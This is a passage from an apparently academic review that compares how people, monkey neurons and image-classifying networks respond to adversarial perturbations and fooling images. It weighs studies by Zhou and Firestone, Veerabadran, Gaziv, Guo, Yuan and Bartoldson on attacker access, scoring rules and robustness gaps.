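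This differs from Zhou and Firestone's result with static patterns, where people scored 29% against a chance level of 12.5%. Those patterns came from an evolutionary program and often had a faint object near the middle. A gradient attack may need only slight changes to the random pixels. If so, people were looking for a faint signal in strong noise, and sensory limits would partly explain the result, although the same noise did not impair the network.

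### Choosing images that many networks agree on

Networks, too, sometimes assign different labels to the same fooling image. If a second network's label also differs from the first's, a person's disagreement with the first network is weak evidence of a special difference between people and machines. Reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues raised this point, and the researchers added an experiment in response.

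The study used 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. With random foils, 100 people chose the networks' label more often than chance. With competing foils, another 100 chose it slightly less often than chance. So people may not choose a label that nearly every network assigns, even when they have only four options.

The choice of images and foils made low agreement more likely, however. One of the researchers had removed any image that looked like a real example of its class. The researchers also based the foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the images. Participants were therefore choosing between a network's label and labels that people tend to think of. The experiment is good evidence that people didn't find the networks' label the most natural one, but poor evidence that nothing in the image suggested it.

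### What remained after the criticism

Firestone was one of the reviewers of this criticism of his own paper. According to the reviews, agreement remained above chance in all eight original experiments, even when measured as Dujmović and colleagues preferred. One review compared the dispute to a diet trial. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the claim that the diet is totally ineffective is false, even if most of them lose very little. Similarly, weak but widespread agreement is enough to refute the description "totally unrecognizable".

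The same review objected to the competing foils because the researchers had picked labels that seemed to them to fit, and other people, who share the human visual system, then agreed. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this was a risk. They said the experiment showed only that agreement dropped considerably when the foils were not random, and not what would happen with all 1,000 labels.

Dujmović and colleagues also denied that the original claims had been so modest. Nguyen and colleagues had said that it was possible to make unrecognisable images, not that every fooling image was one. Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement" and concluded that people could appreciate "deeper features" of the images, because they preferred the network's first choice to its second. Dujmović and colleagues replied that when a network is over 99% sure of its first choice, its second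 choice isn't necessarily the foil that people would find hardest to reject.

On the evidence, many fooling images contain something that helps people guess the network's label, but usually not enough for them to prefer it to every plausible alternative. Experiments with random foils test whether the image helps at all, while those with competing foils test whether it helps enough to make the network's label the preferred choice, so the two results don't conflict.

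Like Buckner, Zhou and Firestone point out that people can separate what a picture resembles from what it is, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier can't, and it usually has no option to answer "none of these". Its confidence is also relative. The usual formula turns the score s for each label into a probability:

probability of label i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. If 999 labels have the same score and "bagel" is 11.5 points ahead, "bagel" gets a probability of 99%, even if all the scores are low. So the network's 99% means that "bagel" fits much better than the other labels, not that the picture looks like a normal bagel. To match the question, researchers can make people choose from the list too, or allow both sides to answer "none of these".

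### Comparing two versions of the same picture

Most adversarial perturbations leave a real object in view, and that object largely determines people's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognizing the object doesn't help people choose an answer. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Only the perturbations could give people a reason to prefer one version.

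The pictures stayed on the screen, without a mask, until the participant answered. Six networks served as guide models. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, well below the 32 of the timed experiment. Participants took part online, at unknown distances from their screens, so the attack optimised each perturbation to work when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Adding a retinal blurring layer to the networks did not reliably and strongly increase the effect on people, which supports the earlier suspicion that the layer isn't essential.

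Each person made 104 choices. Eight were checks with an obvious answer, such as picking the more cat-like of an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat. The program ended a person's session after one failed check, or after two in Experiment 4.

In Experiment 2, 389 people chose between two pictures that both showed an object of the class they were asked about. One perturbation made the networks more confident of that class and the other less. This pairing allows a natural question, such as "Which of these cats looks more like a cat?", but a perturbation could make a cat look more or less cat-like just by sharpening or blurring the picture. Over all four perturbation budgets, people's choices matched the networks' predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing (95% confidence interval).

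Experiment 3 showed 396 people two versions of a photograph. One had a perturbation towards something the photograph didn't show, such as "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. This control is stricter than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. People chose the version with the original perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

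A perturbation and its mirror image may not be equally visible once added to a picture, so people might have chosen whichever version looked more distorted. A separate test found that the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but that this didn't explain people's choices in the main experiment.

Experiment 4, with 389 people, removed the problem in another way. Both versions had a targeted perturbation, for example one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks the question was which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same version both times, succeeding on one question and failing on the other, for an average of 50%. People again scored 5 to 7 points above chance.

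This control makes the question odd. If both pictures show an omelette, people may not know what it means for one to look more like a cat, and may interpret the question in different ways. This confusion would probably weaken the effect, and there is no obvious reason it would make people's answers match the networks'. People may still have relied on simple cues, such as straight edges for a truck or a furry texture for a cat. As with the fooling images, the result shows that the perturbation carried some information about the class, but it does not show that anyone saw an object of that class.

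The effect appeared for every target class or pair of classes in all three experiments, and it grew with the budget. It didn't seem to come from a few unusual pictures. People were also somewhat more likely to choose as predicted on the pictures that most strongly influenced a network outside the group of six, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

### Comparing two guide models

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared how strongly people are influenced by perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions, and from vision transformers. In a version of Experiment 4, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the transformers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

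Experiment 5 compared the two kinds directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards the same class with a budget of 16 levels, and picked the one that looked more like that class. They chose the transformers' version about 61% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. Brightness and contrast did not explain the preference.

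This pairing matches the target class and the budget, but both versions were aimed at the same class, so the experimenters couldn't reverse the question, which was the safeguard in Experiment 4. A person who found the picture with clearer edges a more convincing example of anything would also have favoured the transformers. This explanation is plausible because the preference is much larger than the one-point difference in the other test, although the budget may account for some of the gap. The result therefore doesn't establish that transformers' vision is more like human vision.

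### Noticing a change and being misled by it

A person may notice a perturbation without being misled by it, or be slightly influenced by one they would dismiss as noise. Detection and classification therefore need separate tests. In the distortion test for Experiment 3, which was close to a detection task, people could tell to some extent which version looked more altered. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify the object in single perturbed pictures, and people made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. So the perturbations could look like distortion and bias a paired choice while leaving the object easy to recognise.

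Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had a stronger influence. They measured conspicuousness with a formula for how similar two pictures look, rather than by asking people about each one, so this is only an indirect check.

Comparing a person's detection of tampering with a network's classification makes no sense, because saying that a picture "looks tampered with" and labeling it "dog" are answers to different questions. An ordinary classifier has no label for tampering, so a fair comparison of detection would need a program trained to detect altered pictures. Human detection results can still help to interpret other tests by showing whether people perceived the perturbation at all.

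### 52% against 85.3%

The most informative comparison between people and a network comes from Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiment 4, at the smallest perturbation limit, 2 grey levels. People made the choice predicted from the perturbation on 52% of trials. In the same kind of two-way choice, a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations (a black-box attack) made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials.

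To put the question to a network, a researcher can calculate its score for "cat" on both versions and take the higher one as its choice. ImageNet has no single label for many everyday classes, and has 120 for breeds of dog alone. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore combined the scores of all the labels within a class c when they computed the perturbations:

S_c = log Σ exp(s_i) − log Σ exp(s_j)

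The first sum covers the labels that belong to the class, and the second covers all the others. A class with many labels would have an unfair advantage over one with few, such as bottles, which has seven, so Experiment 4 used equal numbers of labels from the two classes.

A lead of 2 points over guessing is tiny but unlikely to be luck. If the 96 ordinary trials were divided equally among the four budgets, the 389 participants made over 9,000 choices at the 2-level budget. With that many choices, guessing would fall within about 1 point of 50% in 95% of experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues' test, which allows for differences between people, also found the effect significant. A general preference for one picture can't explain the effect, because the same pairs produced different choices when the question changed. People and networks must share some sensitivity to whatever the perturbation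 adds.

The network and the human participants answered the same question with the same two options, so chance was 50% for both. The network scored 35 percentage points above chance, while people scored 2 points above it. The network's lead therefore can't come from a longer list of labels or a different question. Percentages near chance and near 100% are hard to compare directly, so converting them to sensitivities gives a better measure.

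Inattention can't account for much of the difference either. Inattentive people guess and are right half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. But if people were as sensitive as the network whenever they paid attention, they would have to guess on about 94% of trials to average 52%. People who guessed that often would almost certainly have failed the checks.

The limits of human eyesight may explain some of the difference. People can barely see a change of 2 levels, while the network received it in full. But people still averaged only 5 to 7 points above chance across budgets of 2 to 16 levels. The attacker's knowledge of the two also remains unequal, since the tested network probably resembled the six guide models much more than a human brain does.

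### Which question suits which claim

Researchers can pick a question once they have decided what they want to claim, but they also need to give the network an equivalent one.

| Question for people | What it measures | Claim it suits | Equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is this?" | What people ordinarily take the picture to be | People do better in ordinary viewing | Its full list of labels, accepting any that fits the object |
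| "Which of these labels fits best?" | Which label wins among those on offer | Human first-pass processing is more robust, if viewing is brief | The same short list |
| "Has someone altered this picture?" | Whether the change is noticeable | None of the four claims, but it helps to explain a failure to find an effect | A program trained to detect alterations |
| "Which version looks more like a cat?" | Whether the perturbation has even a slight influence | People and networks are sensitive to the same perturbations | Its "cat" scores for both versions |

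Forced choice can also provide evidence of shared sensitivity, as it did when people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, but the foils then need particular care. Researchers can report results with both random and competing foils, choose images by a rule that doesn't depend on how they look to people, and give both the mean agreement and the share of people above chance.

None of the paired results refutes the claim that people would resist the worst perturbation within the budget. The question of which of two omelettes looks more like a cat has no correct answer, and the person choosing may be quite sure that both are omelettes. To refute the claim, an experiment must make people give a wrong answer when the right one is available.

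## Equating the attacker's knowledge

In the paired comparisons, the attacker knew much more about the tested network than about the people, because the models guiding the attack were also networks. Most published tests are even more unequal, because the attacker uses the tested network's own gradient. Nobody can attack a person this way, since it would require a complete model of how that person's visual system turns pixels into an answer.

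### Why results on people are a lower bound

Take the pictures that a person or network names correctly, and let V(ε) be the share of them for which at least one perturbation within the budget ε would cause a wrong answer. Experimenters can't try every perturbation, so they usually test one per picture, computed on a guide model g. Let M(g, ε) be the share of pictures on which this perturbation succeeds. Each success also counts towards V(ε), so

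M(g, ε) ≤ V(ε)

The measured vulnerability M is therefore a lower bound on the true vulnerability V. This is also true for networks, but the bound is usually much closer for them. M is probably near V if the guide model is the tested network itself and the search is long. If the guide model is a different system, M may be far below V, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the result.

Transfer experiments by Awad and colleagues show that the shortfall can be large. An experimenter with only standard guide models would have greatly overestimated the robust networks' robustness, because perturbations from other robust networks did far more damage.

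Experimenters who test people with perturbations from standard networks may be making the same mistake. If people resist these perturbations, a better guide model might still produce ones that work. But if a perturbation changes people's answers and a suitable control doesn't, people are vulnerable to it, whatever later experiments with other guide models show. Comparing a white-box attack on a network with a transferred attack on people therefore tends to exaggerate people's advantage.

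The inequality holds for true rates, but measured rates contain noise. People sometimes press the wrong button, and an experimenter who tries many guide models and reports only the most successful may have picked a lucky result. Estimating a lower bound therefore still requires controls and enough trials.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch in two ways. They can weaken the attack on the tested network by computing the perturbations on a different network, so that people and the tested network both face a transferred attack. They can also strengthen the attack on the brain by fitting the guide model to neural recordings.

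### Perturbations from robust guide models

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared people with a network that also faced only transferred perturbations. The paper also circulates as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, and the researchers' slides give both titles for the same work.

They first measured how much random noise people tolerate. Up to an L2 norm of about 30, noise made almost no difference. People misnamed 13.4% of the noisy pictures and 11.6% of the clean ones. A norm of 30 is about 20 grey levels per pixel value. That is large for research on attacks, where Gaziv and colleagues describe budgets of up to 3 as typical, but small compared with the usual distance of about 130 between two unrelated photographs. They wanted to know whether a deliberate search could find damaging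 perturbations in a range where random ones are harmless.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. A picture about 6 degrees wide appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, without a mask. After a short blank, people chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and people had unlimited time to answer.

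The guide models were four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three robust ones trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, an attacker computed one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other categories.

To correct for inattention, each session included ten pictures of a plain circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention should get right. From the errors on these, the researchers estimated a lapse rate γ, the share of trials on which a person answered at random. They then corrected the measured probability p̂ of choosing a category:

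p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

For someone who lapses on 5% of trials, the correction raises a measured probability of 60% to 62.6%. It was usually small, since the average lapse rate was 4.9% and the median was zero.

Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people at any budget up to 30. With perturbations from the robust network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 were less effective on people. Those from the network trained at 10 also disrupted people, but less at a given budget.

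People had the same task and viewing time in all these conditions, so the difference must come from the guide model. The choice of guide model also helps explain why Elsayed and colleagues found such small effects with standard networks, even though they used a larger perturbation budget (an L2 norm of 48.7, according to Guo and colleagues).

### Did people see something else, or nothing they recognised?

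The 90% error rate doesn't show that people saw a different animal, because someone guessing among nine categories would be wrong 89% of the time. The untargeted perturbations might just have made the objects unrecognisable. Random noise of the same size didn't do that, so the pattern of the perturbations mattered as well as their size.

The targeted perturbations provide much better evidence. At a budget of 30, people chose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The standard network's perturbations had no such effect, and neither did blending the photograph with a picture from the target category at the same budget. Making a dog hard to recognise gives people no reason to answer "crab", so these perturbations must have added something that people took for features of the target.

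The effect wasn't confined to photographs like those the networks had trained on. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted attack from other starting points:

| Starting picture | People choosing the target category |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original data set | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from another source | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
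| Random noise | 70% |

They also tried nine new animal targets, including koala, octopus and zebra. For each, they averaged the network's internal responses to 60 photographs and altered the starting picture until the network's response to it came close to that average. This also shifted people's answers towards the targets, though less strongly. When pictures were perturbed towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people could often recognise both. Three at once was much harder within the budget.

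Gaziv and colleagues call the short routes between categories "wormholes". They don't claim that every picture has a route to every category. A success rate of 60% suggests that some routes don't exist or that the guide model failed to find them.

These results go further than the paired comparisons, in which people only had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Here the original category was among the nine buttons, but people usually chose a different one. If the original category is still the right answer for a picture altered this much, this is direct evidence against the claim that people resist every perturbation within this budget, at least after a brief look.

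### People compared with a second robust network

For the comparison with people, Gaziv and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 in the same way as the guide model but from different random starting weights. The attacker never used this second network's gradient. The perturbation budget had to be about twice as large to cause the same error rate in people as in the second network.

A factor of two is much less than the usual contrast between people and standard networks suggests, but it probably still overstates people's advantage over this robust network. The guide model and the second network had the same design, training pictures and training method, so the attack on the network was grey-box. The attack on people was black-box, because a human brain shares none of these with the guide model.

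A better guide model for people could only lower the amount of perturbation needed to fool them. The amount needed to fool the network could also fall under a white-box attack, but probably not by much, because perturbations transferred better between robust networks than between standard ones. The brief viewing time and the limits of the eye may also have protected people somewhat. The factor of two therefore doesn't reliably measure how much more robust human vision is, though none of this proves that a white-box attack on a person would close the gap.

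Using only transferred perturbations isn't enough to make a comparison fair. When the guide model and the second network were both standard, the second network was highly sensitive to the perturbations and people hardly responded. The attack was transferred in both cases, but it was well suited only to the network.

### Does a longer look protect people?

People had 200 milliseconds of viewing time in the main experiment, so they might have recovered with more. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports a test with viewing times from about 17 to 800 milliseconds and an L2 budget of 20. The disruption stayed about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. At shorter viewing times, it rose slightly or not at all.

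Feedback has time to act in 800 milliseconds, and a viewer can usually move their eyes, but neither restored the original answers. Because the robust guide models were feedforward, this weakens one explanation of the 2018 results, that perturbations from feedforward networks fail once people have time for recurrent processing. People may still give the original answers for some pictures if they can study them for several seconds, which this test didn't allow.

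### Attacking neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

The other way to reduce the mismatch is to learn more about the brain under attack. Guo and colleagues did this with electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They studied 21 recording sites, each of which picks up impulses from several neighbouring neurons. For site i, picture x and budget ε, they defined sensitivity as the largest change in response that a perturbation can cause:

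s_i(x, ε) = max |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where r_i is the site's response. They averaged this over many pictures and divided it by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean pictures. The division is necessary because neurons fire a certain number of impulses per second, while the numbers in a network have no natural unit. If a site's responses to clean pictures have a standard deviation of 40 impulses per second and a perturbation changes its response by 20, its normalised sensitivity is 0.5. If a network unit's responses have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a perturbation changes its response by 2, the figure is 10.

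The attack ran over six days:

1. The researchers took a robust ResNet-50 and added a layer with 21 outputs, one for each recording site. On the first day this layer had random weights.
2. For each site, they used PGD to find perturbations that should raise or lower its response as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, in random order, and recorded the responses.
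4. They trained the whole model on these recordings and repeated the attack the next day with new pictures.

At an L2 budget of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, probably because the attacker's model of the sites had improved, as the lower-bound argument predicts. If the experiment had stopped on the second day, the neurons would have seemed much more robust.

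Guo and colleagues also avoided mistaking noise for sensitivity. A site's response varies slightly between showings, so the average absolute change would be above zero even if the perturbation did nothing. They therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then cancels out on average, and any wrong predictions make the estimate too low.

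The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units of a standard ResNet-50, which agrees with the common view that the primate visual system is more robust. But the units of two robust networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The researchers used a white-box attack on the network units but an imperfect model to attack the sites. A better attack on the sites could only make them look more sensitive, so the units of the robust networks were at least as robust as the sites on this measure.

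Each site responds more strongly to some categories than to others, and the perturbations could also overturn these preferences. With an average budget of 4, the attacker could make a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred. At a budget of 10, such pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for clean pictures from the most preferred category. The perturbed pictures still usually didn't look like that category.

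### Why single sites don't settle what an animal perceives

The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen, so the experiment didn't directly measure what it perceived. Recognition also depends on many neurons at once, while each perturbation targeted a single site. Suppose a later brain area identifies dogs in pictures by averaging the responses of 100 sites. A perturbation that shifts one site by 2 standard deviations shifts the average by only 0.02, though the average would shift by the full 2 if all 100 sites moved that far in the same direction. Measuring sensitivity one site at a time doesn't show which of these happens.

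Another result from Guo and colleagues suggests that neurons can respond to changes that don't reach awareness. They showed 50 people pairs of pictures in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations designed for the monkey's sites at an L2 budget of 1, which was strong enough to affect its neurons, people were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On easy checks with two different photographs, they were right 97.4% of the time.

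Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why neurons can be this sensitive when perception seems so stable. Object recognition in primates may be less robust than it looks, or some process may correct the errors, either across many neurons in the same area or in a later area. The 2023 experiment on people supports the first explanation, but it allowed much larger perturbations, so some correction of small ones remains possible.

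### From monkey neurons to people's answers

An earlier experiment, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), did connect neurons with what people report. It used faces because some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond selectively to them. The researchers fitted a ResNet-101 to the responses of 22 such neurons in one monkey, then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the pattern of responses that monkey faces produce. The average change was between 14 and 28 grey levels per pixel, so the larger perturbations were easy to see.

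People recruited online saw each picture for at least a second, with no visual mask, and decided whether it showed a human or a monkey. At the largest perturbation budget, they called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. When the faces had general damage of the same size, such as noise or blur, they did so at most 14% of the time. Perturbations computed on 14 standard networks mostly failed to change people's answers, even though people could see them and the networks failed at the smallest budget.

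The results from the monkeys' neurons were weaker. The researchers trained a program to tell from the neurons' responses whether a clean picture showed a human or a monkey face, then applied it to the altered pictures. The most successful method used an image-translation network to make human faces look like monkey faces, and the program classified 21% of these altered faces as monkeys. When the researchers turned the same changes upside down, the figure was 16%, which was not significantly lower. When they altered monkey faces to look human, even plain image damage often changed the program's classification, so they drew no conclusion from that test.

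Knowledge of the neurons wasn't always an advantage. The best way to make people see a human face in a monkey's face was to blend the picture with a real human face that had been shifted and stretched to match, which worked 77% of the time. Blending a face into random noise worked 94% of the time. The model of the neurons clearly beat simple blending only at turning human faces into monkey faces.

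Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much an image had to change to fool people or the 14 standard networks half the time. The table converts their figures into the average change per pixel.

| Change | People | Standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 grey levels | 1.4 grey levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 grey levels | 2.1 grey levels |
| Random noise to human face | 8 grey levels (estimated from larger changes) | 73 grey levels |

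For the two changes from one kind of face to another, the perturbation had to be 19 and 11 times as large for people as for the networks. Yuan and colleagues report a factor of over 100 because they measure the squared size. They say this is probably an overestimate, since they could optimise directly against the networks but not against people.

The reversed ranking in the last row does not mean that the networks were more robust. People chose between "face" and "non-face", while the networks had to prefer "human face" to 1,000 other labels. The attack on the networks also failed to find the best perturbation. Replacing the noise with the closest photograph of a face would have fooled them with an average change of about 43 levels. Even an attacker with full access to a network can therefore seriously underestimate its vulnerability.

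The researchers also reversed the usual direction of transfer by showing the standard networks the perturbations they had designed for the monkey neurons. The networks failed on 80% to 100% of the human faces altered to look like monkeys, even at the smallest budget, while people had failed on 64% at the largest. The networks did worse even though the attack targeted a primate brain. The test isn't completely neutral, because the model of the neurons was built on a ResNet and the 14 networks included other ResNets. But it suggests that the difference between people and standard networks doesn't come only from the attacker's better knowledge of the networks.

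### Steering several neural sites at once

In principle, an attacker who could control many neurons together would have a better chance of changing what an animal perceives. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried this with groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. They aimed to push a group's combined response in a chosen direction while changing it as little as possible in any other. For example, a perturbation might raise one site's response and leave the others unchanged.

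On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to over 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the sites' responses and computed perturbations for new photographs. They showed the perturbed versions to the monkey the next day. On average, the response shifted by 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, 2.6 times as much as in the unwanted ones. A site's normal range covers about 4 standard deviations. The method worked about as well when the monkeys saw rapid sequences of picture details that imitated eye movements around a scene.

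This partly answers the objection that an attack on one site may leave its neighbours undisturbed. But ten sites are a tiny sample of the inferior temporal cortex, which has roughly 10 million neurons. The researchers judged the perturbations nearly imperceptible by looking at the pictures themselves. They didn't test whether a monkey or a person would name the pictures differently. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception, in which case an attacker could change the measured responses a great deal without changing what the animal sees.

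The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much an attacker loses by working on a fitted copy of the target. The model predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. To find out why, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues replaced the monkey with a simulation built from units of the same network that their model used. The attacker then had the right network and only had to learn how its units mapped onto the simulated sites. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio of wanted to unwanted effects was a fifth of what the model predicted.

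With a real brain, the guide model's design is also wrong, so the loss could be greater. The simulation shows that even a good copy is a poor substitute for the original. But it measured how selective the perturbations were, not how often they would change an answer, so the factor of five doesn't convert into an error rate for people.

An attacker also has to know which picture the person or animal will see. The model predicted that no single perturbation, added unchanged to every photograph, would steer the sites in a chosen direction, so each picture needed its own.

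### How access changes the size of the gap

The reported gap between people and networks varies widely between studies, partly because the attackers had different access to the systems they tested.

| Study | Attack on people or monkeys | Attack on the network | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Model of monkey neurons, or blending with a real face | White-box, on standard networks | People need 11 to 19 times as much change to a face |
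| Guo and colleagues | Model fitted to the same neurons over six days | White-box | Standard units about 10 times as sensitive as the sites, robust units slightly less sensitive |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | Transfer from a robust network | Transfer from the same network to a near copy | People need about twice as much change |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Transfer from six networks | Transfer from the same six networks to another | People 2 points above guessing, network 35 points above |

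The gap is more than tenfold in Yuan and colleagues' study and about twofold in the 2023 experiment. But the 2023 experiment both limited the attacker's access and replaced the standard networks with a robust one, so the two figures alone don't show which change mattered more.

The other results suggest that the type of network matters most. Guo and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the robust units but only partial access to the monkey's neurons, and the robust units were still slightly less sensitive. Standard networks were far more sensitive than people even in tests with only transferred perturbations. Unequal access exaggerates the weakness of standard networks, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

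### Would newer guide models do better?

ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, produced the strongest effects on people in these experiments. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo name other designs as a subject for future work. The lower-bound argument implies that a guide model closer to human vision could reveal vulnerabilities at smaller budgets, but we would learn nothing new about people from a worse one.

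Greater robustness doesn't necessarily make a network's perturbations more effective on people. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 10 were less effective than those from the network trained with a budget of 3. The title of a 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues, which included online testing, also states that robustness "does not entail human-aligned categorization". An experimenter therefore can't assume that perturbations from the network ranked most robust will work on people.

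Vision transformers are an obvious candidate, since people preferred their perturbations in Veerabadran and colleagues' direct comparison, though perhaps only because those perturbations had stronger edges. Robust vision-language models are another candidate, but McDonald and colleagues didn't test these models' perturbations on people.

A useful test would repeat the nine-category experiment with perturbations from a robust ResNet-50, a robust vision transformer and the robust image encoder of a vision-language model. People would see all three kinds of perturbation at the same budgets and viewing times, along with flipped controls. Each comparison network should differ from the guide model in both design and training data, since a copy of the guide trained from new starting weights gives the attacker too much help. If perturbations from one of the newer guide models misled people at an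 L2 budget of 10 as often as the old model's do at 20, the twofold advantage measured in 2023 would partly reflect a limitation of the old guide model.

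## Scoring the comparison and judging the conclusion

The way researchers score answers can make a comparison misleading, even if they match the picture, viewing time, question and attacker for humans and machines. Before counting errors, they must decide what the right answer is for a perturbed picture.

### What counts as an error

If human judgement defines the correct answer, no perturbation can count as fooling most people, because once most people called a cat a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer.

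Elsayed and colleagues contrast naming a picture with deciding whether a number is prime. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what people think, and people in a hurry would often get it wrong. A picture, however, has no correct label independent of human judgment. Once an attacker has altered a photograph, it probably no longer matches any real scene, and it is hard to say what its true class would be.

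Elsayed and colleagues keep the clean photograph's label as the correct answer, judging their perturbations too small to change the class that a person with unlimited time would see. This works well for a test of brief viewing, because people with unlimited time can set the standard for people who see the image only briefly. It works less well for testing the claim that people resist perturbations however long they look, because the people being tested then have as much time as the people who set the standard.

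Keeping the starting label causes the opposite problem when the budget is large. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm, so an attacker with that budget could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Everyone who answered "dog" would count as fooled, although they were right about the picture they saw.

The experiments on people used several scoring rules, and a high score means something different under each:

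| Test | Answer the researchers counted | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, cat perturbed towards "dog" | "Dog" | A mistake, if the picture still shows a cat |
| Elsayed and colleagues, aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" | "Dog" rather than "cat" | An influence on people's choice |
| Gaziv and colleagues, untargeted | Any category except the starting one | A changed answer, and a mistake only if the original animal is still there |
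| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | The attacker's category | An influence towards that category, and a mistake on the same condition |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired pictures | The version the networks favoured | An influence on people's choice |

Gaziv and colleagues put "errors" in quotation marks when they describe their scoring, and mostly write that the perturbations disrupted what people perceived. This caution is justified because their 90% figure shows only that people's answers changed. Whether people were mistaken depends on what the pictures still showed. A separate group could settle this by labelling the perturbed pictures beforehand, with unlimited time and the option to answer "cannot tell". If that group no longer gave a picture its original label, a different answer after a brief look wouldn't count as an error.

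### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such pictures in a standard test of robust networks that uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, truck and ship. Their best network correctly classified 73.7% of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, a record at the time.

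That left 2,629 pictures the network got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high, then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. Seeing the same picture a second time may have helped them a little with the clean versions. Some of the pictures were also hard before the attack. The network misnamed 6.3% of the clean test set, so about 630 of the 2,629 pictures must have been ones it already got wrong.

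To estimate people's accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly name all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. Adding the roughly 1,675 others that the average rater named correctly gives 90.5%. This is an upper estimate, because the raters didn't see the 7,371 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that it also doesn't measure how people would do if the attacker had targeted them.

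Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe the pictures as clearly showing an object of the wrong class. In the rest, the raters could find no clear object.

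When the researchers left out the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5% and people's estimated accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.5%. We learn nothing new about human vision from the rise for people, because the researchers had removed pictures that people failed to name. If they had removed every such picture, people would have scored 100% and would again have been right by definition. One group of people should therefore decide which pictures are valid, and a different group should take the test.

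A separate calculation also put the limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. With training pictures of ideal quality, E was 0.48, which corresponds to 90% accuracy under their conversion (1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss). A second formula gave 0.52, or 87%. Because the two formulas differ by three points, the first one's close match with the human estimate is partly luck, but both results suggest that the best possible score on this test is below 100%. If people score at most 90.5%, the network is up to 17 points behind them rather than 26.

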